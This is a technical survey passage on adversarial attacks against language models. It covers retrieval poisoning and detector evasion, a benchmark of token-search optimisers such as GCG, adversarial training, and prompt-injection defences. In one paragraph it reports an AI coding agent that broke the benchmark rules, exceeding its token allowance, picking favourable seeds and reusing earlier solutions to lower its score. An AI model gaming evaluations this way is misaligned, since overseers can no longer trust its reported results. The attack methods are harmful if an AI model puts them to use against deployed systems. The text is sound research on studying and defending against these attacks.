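Many language-model systems first retrieve documents related to the user's query. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the system picks the documents whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the query's vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) state in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that it is NP-hard to find a prefix that raises a document's similarity above an unknown threshold.

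A separate argument shows that reaching a threshold is hard even for an embedding that just adds up its token vectors. Subset sum would work again here, but *exact cover* avoids very large numbers. In this NP-complete problem, the task is to choose from a list of three-item sets so that every item is in exactly one chosen set. Each token stands for a set, and its vector has a 1 for each item in that set and a 0 elsewhere. The query's vector has a 1 for every item.

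The attacker may use any token at any position, any number of times. With six items, the tokens {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} add up to (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which has a similarity of 1 to the query. The tokens {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} add up to (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0), which has a similarity of 0.87. With 30 items and ten tokens, the attacker can reach 1 if an exact cover exists and at most 0.97 otherwise.

The problem is hard because cosine similarity divides by the length of the text's vector. Without this division, each token would add a fixed amount to the score, and the attacker would only need to repeat the best one.

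Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, considers an attacker whose text must have a similarity high enough for the system to retrieve it but low enough to escape a detector. Gowda claims that achieving this with a limited number of token edits is NP-hard, by a reduction from the *closest-vector problem*. That problem is to find the combination of given basis vectors closest to a target point, using integer coefficients, which may be negative.

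The reduction uses a finite vocabulary with one token for each basis vector. The embedding adds up the vectors of the tokens that occur in the text, counting each token once, so every coefficient is 0 or 1. With the basis vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), the text can reach only four points: (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). The closest-vector problem also allows (6, −2), which is the right answer for the target (6.5, −2.2). Counting repeated tokens would not fix the reduction, because coefficients still could not be negative and a coefficient of one million would require a million tokens.

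Extra tokens for negative and repeatedly doubled basis vectors would solve this while keeping the vocabulary finite. But cosine similarity compares directions, not distances, so it cannot distinguish (2, 2) from (6, 6). The printed reduction therefore does not prove the claim. The claim itself is correct, because the exact-cover construction proves it for an attacker who starts with an empty text and needs a similarity between 0.97 and 1. (For larger problems, the lower limit has to move closer to 1.)

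Gowda also points out that the problem becomes easy if the attacker may choose any vector instead of a sequence of tokens, as long as the embedding network stays within one linear region. As with classifiers, a general hardness result does not guarantee that a particular system is safe. In Gowda's experiments, greedy synonym substitution evaded the detector for 80% to 100% of the texts, with about four or five changes per text and no loss in retrieval.

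### Comparing optimisers at equal compute

*Claudini* (2026) compares 33 published search methods with new ones that AI coding agents wrote. The agents repeatedly proposed a method, programmed it, tested it and used the result to design the next one. Each search had to make a language model produce ten random tokens by choosing the 15 tokens that made up the model's entire input. Random targets have no meaning that a method could exploit, so the test measures the quality of the optimiser alone. For the same reason, the benchmark leaves out most components designed specifically to get around safety training.

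Every search had the same computing budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per target. This is fairer than an equal number of queries when some methods use gradients, because a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. For a model with seven billion parameters, the budget covers about 290,000 loss evaluations without gradients. Testing every single-token replacement at 15 positions takes 750,000 evaluations, even with a vocabulary of 50,000, so ordinary greedy search would use up its budget before completing its first step.

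The table shows the average loss on targets that the agents had not seen during development. GCG is the gradient-guided greedy search that succeeded in 2023 where earlier searches had mostly failed. Each of the other columns gives the lowest loss that any method of that kind reached on the model.

| Model | GCG | Best published method, standard settings | Best published method, tuned | Best new method |
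|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 2.93 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 2.15 | 2.01 | 0.40 |

The benchmark's formula sums the loss over all ten target tokens, but the reported values appear to be averages per token. Guessing uniformly from 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 per token, or 108 over ten tokens, while the weakest methods end with losses between 10 and 25. If the values are averages, a loss of 4.04 corresponds to a typical probability of 2% per target token, and a loss of 0.27 to 76%.

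The new methods are far ahead on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, even though the agents never worked on Llama-3-8B. On Gemma-7B, the difference between 2.44 and 2.33 is negligible, because the losses vary by more than 1 between targets. Published methods do better on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, although the agents had used Llama-2-7B for development. Averaged over all five models, the best single new method has a loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned published method and 3.23 for the best published method with standard settings.

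The ranking of the published methods also depends on the model. ADC, which starts with mixtures of tokens and gradually turns them into single tokens, has the lowest loss on Gemma-2-2B, but on Qwen-2.5-7B its loss is 8.62, worse than GCG's. Tuning ADC on Qwen-2.5-7B reduced its loss there to 5.24 but raised it on the other four models.

Every method had the same budget for each search, but not for the design work beforehand. The automatic tuning tried 100 settings for each of 25 published methods, all on Qwen-2.5-7B, while the agents ran 100 experiments across three models. The tuned methods may therefore have been at a disadvantage on the other four models.

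Most of the new methods combine parts of published ones. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 on the development targets for Qwen-2.5-7B when it started with the full library of methods, compared with 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access. The few new ideas mainly help a search escape a local optimum, for instance by changing some tokens at random when progress stalls.

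A fair comparison also has to control for more than computation. In a separate experiment on another model, an agent that had run out of real improvements began to use more free tokens than the rules allowed, select favourable random seeds and start from its earlier solutions. Its loss on the development target fell sharply, but the gains did not carry over to new targets.

### What a lower loss proves about the optimum

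As with classifiers, if two searches have the same model, target and number of free tokens, the weaker one missed the optimum by at least the difference between their losses. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the average loss of the best tuned published method is therefore at least 1.97 above the true minimum, and GCG's is at least 7.35 above it. The searches used equal compute, so these differences can't be explained by the better search running longer.

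But the comparison does not locate the minimum, because the only lower limit on a loss is zero. On Llama-2-7B, the minimum could be anywhere between 0 and 3.05. The new methods may all miss the same solutions, so their failure to get below 3.05 does not make it more likely that 3.05 is the minimum.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, a shortcut narrows the range much further. An agent built on GPT-5.5 noticed that the ten target tokens fit into the 15 free positions, so a search can start with the target already in the input. This lowered the average loss to 0.04. *Claudini* leaves the shortcut out of its main comparison because the gain comes from the starting point and not from a better optimiser. The result still shows that the average minimum lies between 0 and 0.04, so even the best new method in the table, at 0.27, is at least 0.23 above the minimum.

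Like the brute-force tests of 2023, the shortcut gives evaluators a known solution before the search begins. Similar shortcuts probably exist for the other models, since *Claudini* describes the task as achievable whenever there are more free tokens than target tokens. Much of the remaining loss on Llama-2-7B may therefore come from weak searches, but the published figures for the shortcut cover only Qwen-2.5-7B.

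The same team programmed the published methods and evaluated the new ones in *Claudini*, so an independent replication would make the results more convincing. It would be especially useful for methods that lost some of their components in the adaptation, because *Claudini* warns that a low rank in this test does not prove that a method is weak in its original setting. The team has released its code, so other researchers can repeat the comparison. They could also run the shortcut on the other four models to show how much of the remaining loss there comes from the search.

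## Does a stronger search make adversarial training work better?

Adversarial training makes a model more robust by teaching it the correct labels of altered texts found by a search. Stronger searches usually produce more robust models, especially on long texts, but they can make training hundreds of times slower. The robustness gained from a fast search often holds against stronger attacks, although testing with the fast search alone overstates that robustness.

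### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights θ to lower the loss L, which for a classifier is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true label. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging version of each text instead:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of max L(θ, x′, y), with x′ in the search space of x

Here x is a training text and y is its label. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, with the loss as the score. The outer step updates the model on the text the search returns. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) add the loss on the original text with equal weight, so that the model also learns from unaltered texts.

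An inexact search returns a text whose loss is at most the maximum, so training on that text lowers only a lower bound on the true objective. In the earlier film sentence, greedy search reached a wrong-label probability of 0.45, a loss of −ln 0.55, or 0.60. The worst case has a probability of 0.80 and a loss of 1.61. If an update lowers the greedy text's wrong-label probability to 0.20, the measured loss falls to 0.22, but the worst case may still be at 0.80. Searches that stop at the first success add to the error because they may return a text at 0.51, with a loss of 0.71, when another at 0.99 has a loss of 4.61. Certified training avoids this problem by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

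Adversarial training can still work when the search understates the worst-case loss, because altered texts share words. An update that weakens the effect of "crafty" in one text may also protect the model against many other altered texts, including some the search never tried.

### What the search costs

The number of extra queries is the queries per text times the number of texts times the number of epochs, or passes through the training set. Suppose a training set has 20,000 film reviews and training lasts three epochs. Liu and colleagues measured the average queries per text below on IMDB reviews of up to 100 words, with different target models and substitutes.

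| Search | Queries per text | Total queries | Time at 1,000 queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by weighted saliency | 153 | 9.2 million | 2.6 hours |
| Particle swarm | 5,375 | 322.5 million | 3.7 days |

Ordinary training on one text, including the backward pass, takes about as much computation as three queries, so the three epochs of ordinary training take as much as 180,000 queries. The faster search takes about 50 times as much computation as those three epochs, and the slower one about 1,800 times as much.

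One way to reduce computation is to search *offline*, which means attacking a finished model once, adding the altered texts to the training set and training a new model. This removes the number of epochs from the product. *Online* training instead runs a new search against the current model at every step.

Yoo and Qi chose a compromise called A2T. Before each of three adversarial epochs, it searches for altered texts equal in number to 20% of the training set. It ranks words by gradient and checks similarity with a smaller encoder. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 17,268 seconds with TextFooler, 8,760 when gradient ranking replaced deletion ranking, and 5,988 with A2T.

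When an attack fails, A2T tries another text, so it saves less as the model improves. At the initial attack success rate of 42.9% on IMDB test reviews, finding 4,000 altered texts would take about 9,300 attacks. At the final rate of 12.7%, attacking all 20,000 training reviews would yield only about 2,500. More altered texts did not always help. In an IMDB test that varied the share of altered texts from 0 to 100%, 20% gave the most robust model.

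### Random, greedy and best-first search in training

The most direct comparison of searches comes from Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*. They fixed the search space, allowing synonyms for up to 10% of the words, and trained models with three kinds of search:

- Random sampling draws altered texts from the space. The online version queries the model on 1,000 of them and keeps the most damaging.
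- TextFooler uses word importance ranking.
- Best-first search keeps the texts it has scored in a queue and always continues from the most damaging one, so it can return to an earlier text when a promising line of changes fails. It also picks a position before trying all the substitutes there, which reduces the queries per step from about nk to n + k.

During training, guided searches were limited to 1,000 queries per text. The table shows accuracy under a combined attack with TextFooler and best-first search, each with 2,000 queries. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a paragraph. The table also includes FreeLB, which shifts word vectors along the gradient instead of replacing words.

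| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Slowdown on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 1× |
| FreeLB | 82.1% | 62.5% | 55.8% | 1.8× |
| Random, offline, 1 per text | 83.5% | 50.3% | 52.2% | 1.5× |
| Random, offline, 8 per text | 83.3% | 60.9% | 61.3% | 8× |
| TextFooler, offline | 83.5% | 49.0% | 61.5% | 56× |
| Best-first, offline | 84.6% | 54.3% | 62.3% | 60× |
| Random, online | 84.9% | 68.5% | 66.0% | 249× |
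| TextFooler, online | 84.0% | 67.4% | 65.3% | 58× |
| Best-first, online | 85.3% | 78.9% | 68.7% | 271× |

The offline results favor searches that take little compute. On IMDB, training on eight random texts per review gave higher accuracy under attack than training on one text from best-first search, and took about an eighth of the time. Ivgi and Berant conclude that the common practice of searching offline seems misguided. But random sampling made up for weaker texts by supplying more of them. With one altered text per original, best-first search was 4 points ahead on IMDB and 10 points ahead on BoolQ.

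The benefit of a better search is clearer in online training, because random sampling and best-first search took about equally long on IMDB. Best-first search was 10.4 points ahead on IMDB and 2.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Each of these online results comes from a single training run. The IMDB lead is much larger than the variation between repeated runs of the methods that need less compute, but the BoolQ lead could be partly chance.

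On SST-2, all three online searches came within 1.3 points of one another. Even random sampling is likely to find the worst version of a sentence there, because an average sentence has only about 28 allowed versions, compared with about 10⁶⁴ for an IMDB review.

### Testing with a stronger search

Many studies test a trained model only with the attack used to train it. Lei and colleagues altered 20% of their training texts with their own attack, which paraphrases sentences before it replaces words, and retrained once. Accuracy under attack rose in all six cases.

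| Dataset | Convolutional network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| News | 35.4% → 40.0% | 16.5% → 32.7% |
| Emails | 48.6% → 54.2% | 31.1% → 50.1% |
| Yelp | 23.1% → 44.4% | 30.0% → 46.7% |

Lei and colleagues report no test with a stronger search, so the gain on Yelp may be partly specific to their attack.

Ivgi and Berant tested each model with four searches at 2,000 queries. The IMDB results show how much robustness carries over and how misleading a weak test can be.

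| Training | Under random search | Under TextFooler | Under best-first search | Under genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.1% | 70.2% | 49.9% | 54.1% |
| TextFooler, offline | 67.7% | 77.5% | 52.5% | 56.7% |
| Random, online | 87.0% | 76.4% | 68.5% | 79.6% |
| TextFooler, online | 81.1% | 84.2% | 69.7% | 73.7% |
| Best-first, online | 87.0% | 84.9% | 79.0% | 81.9% |

Offline training with TextFooler mostly improved robustness to TextFooler itself. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points under that attack but only 2.6 under best-first search, and it fell by 5.4 under random search. Online training with TextFooler worked much better, raising accuracy by 14.0 points under TextFooler and 19.8 under best-first search, which is the stronger attack.

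But even when a gain carries over, a weak search can overstate a model's robustness. The model trained online with random sampling kept 87.0% accuracy under random search but 68.5% under best-first search. The best model's true robust accuracy may also be well below 79.0%, because none of the four searches was stronger than the one it was trained on, except in having a larger budget. On ordinary models, best-first search found still more successful texts when its budget rose above 2,000.

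Liu and colleagues found a smaller effect with offline retraining on IMDB. They made one set of altered texts with weighted-saliency ranking and another with local search, retrained a classifier on each, and attacked both new models with both searches. (The results table names BERT as the target, but its starting figures are those of the convolutional classifier.)

| Attack in the test | Success before | After training on weighted-saliency texts | After training on local-search texts |
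|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted saliency | 82.8% | 75.4% | 74.2% |
| Local search | 85.6% | 80.2% | 78.2% |

Training on weighted-saliency texts lowered the stronger attack's success rate by 5.4 points, about three quarters of the 7.4-point drop under the weaker attack. Training on local-search texts lowered success by a further 1.3 to 2.0 points. This difference is so small that repeated training runs are needed to tell whether stronger search helps, because sampling error alone is about one point for roughly 2,000 attacked texts.

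Yoo and Qi argue that A2T, an attack that needs much less computation, is enough to train robust models. They ran A2T and attacks from the literature against BERT before and after A2T training. The table shows attack success rates, so lower figures mean a more robust model.

| Attack in the test | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
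| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| Weighted saliency | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

The gains carry over well on IMDB but barely at all on SNLI, where three of the attacks still succeed on about nine texts in ten. Search strength does not explain this pattern. Particle-swarm search is the most thorough of the four, yet on three of the datasets more of the gain carried over to it than to TextFooler. The attacks also use different substitutes and constraints, so a model may fail because an attack uses substitutes that A2T never allowed.

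A test of an adversarially trained model must run a new search against that model, because reusing texts that fooled the old model can overstate the new model's robustness. The A2T-trained BERT correctly classified 94% of a set of IMDB texts with which TextFooler had fooled the ordinary BERT, but when TextFooler attacked the A2T-trained model directly, it still succeeded on 66.0% of reviews.

The earlier figures from Huang and colleagues let us test models trained on HotFlip's examples against exhaustive search, the strictest test. With typos in film reviews, training raised accuracy by 38.4 points under HotFlip but only 15.5 under exhaustive search. With synonyms the gains were 5.5 and 4.8 points, and with typos in news items they were 10.1 and 16.5. Training on a weak search therefore improved robustness to exhaustive search in all three spaces, but in the first, the gain measured with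 HotFlip was more than twice the gain under exhaustive search.

A stronger search can also do harm if the search space contains texts whose meaning has changed, because the model then learns from wrong labels. In a user study by Ivgi and Berant, human accuracy on BoolQ was 89.0% for the original texts, 91.5% for randomly altered ones and 83.5% for those from best-first search. Yoo and Qi suspect a similar problem in a variant of A2T that takes substitutes from a language model. Training with this variant lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered texts by 0.5 to 2.4 points across all four datasets.

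### Searching between the words

The inner search can use blends of words instead of real texts. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) let each position hold any weighted average of the vectors of its allowed words. The set of these averages is called the *convex hull* of the vectors. Gradient steps adjust all the averaging weights at once, and a penalty pushes each position towards a single word.

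The hull contains every allowed text, so the maximum loss over the hull is at least as high as the worst-case loss over those texts. Gradient steps may not reach that maximum, so this method gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

Dong and colleagues compared several inner searches by attacking the trained IMDB classifiers with word substitutions. Each cell lists accuracy under a genetic attack first and under weighted-saliency ranking second.

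| Inner search | LSTM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% / 0.2% | 7.0% / 11.3% |
| Ball around the original vectors | 20.1% / 11.7% | 36.7% / 46.2% |
| Words chosen by a linear estimate | 72.5% / 66.7% | 51.2% / 74.1% |
| Convex hull | 79.0% / 77.1% | 78.2% / 76.2% |

The ball does not depend on where the substitutes lie, and it gives by far the weakest protection of the three. The choice of region therefore matters, as well as how thoroughly it is searched. The convolutional network trained with the linear estimate has an accuracy of 74.1% under one attack and 51.2% under the other, which again shows that a single test can mislead.

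### Training language models against searched attacks

Training large language models on attacks found by search is harder because an attacker who can choose tokens freely has far more options. According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), early methods ran compute-intensive discrete searches during training. Work from 2024 instead made continuous changes to the token vectors, which was orders of magnitude more efficient and still considerably improved robustness to discrete attacks.

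Some weaknesses remain after such training. *MixAT* (2025) combines continuous changes with reworded prompts and reports almost perfect robustness to most prompt-based attacks, but slightly less to GCG, the gradient-guided token search. When GCG's texts made up 10% of the training mix, robustness to GCG improved and robustness to the other attacks stayed about the same. Adding a small number of examples that take a lot of compute to find may therefore be enough to fix a weakness that remains after training on easier-to-find ones.

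*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that a language model processes, such as an email or a web page. Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence, trains on injections from a fixed template and is robust only to that kind of attack. Reported success rates against it are below 10% for these static attacks but above 95% for the strongest searches that adapt to the model.

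Chen and colleagues instead train on the best of 240 injections per text. One language model proposes injections, the target model responds, and a judge scores the results to guide the next round. This reduced attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 across three adaptive attacks, compared with Meta-SecAlign. With a new training loss added, the attack success rate on the agent benchmark AgentDojo was 8.8%, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The gain held even though the attacker in that test used a different search with a larger budget of 800 attempts per task. The new loss accounts for a further reduction by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6, so the stronger search explains only part of the drop to 8.8%.
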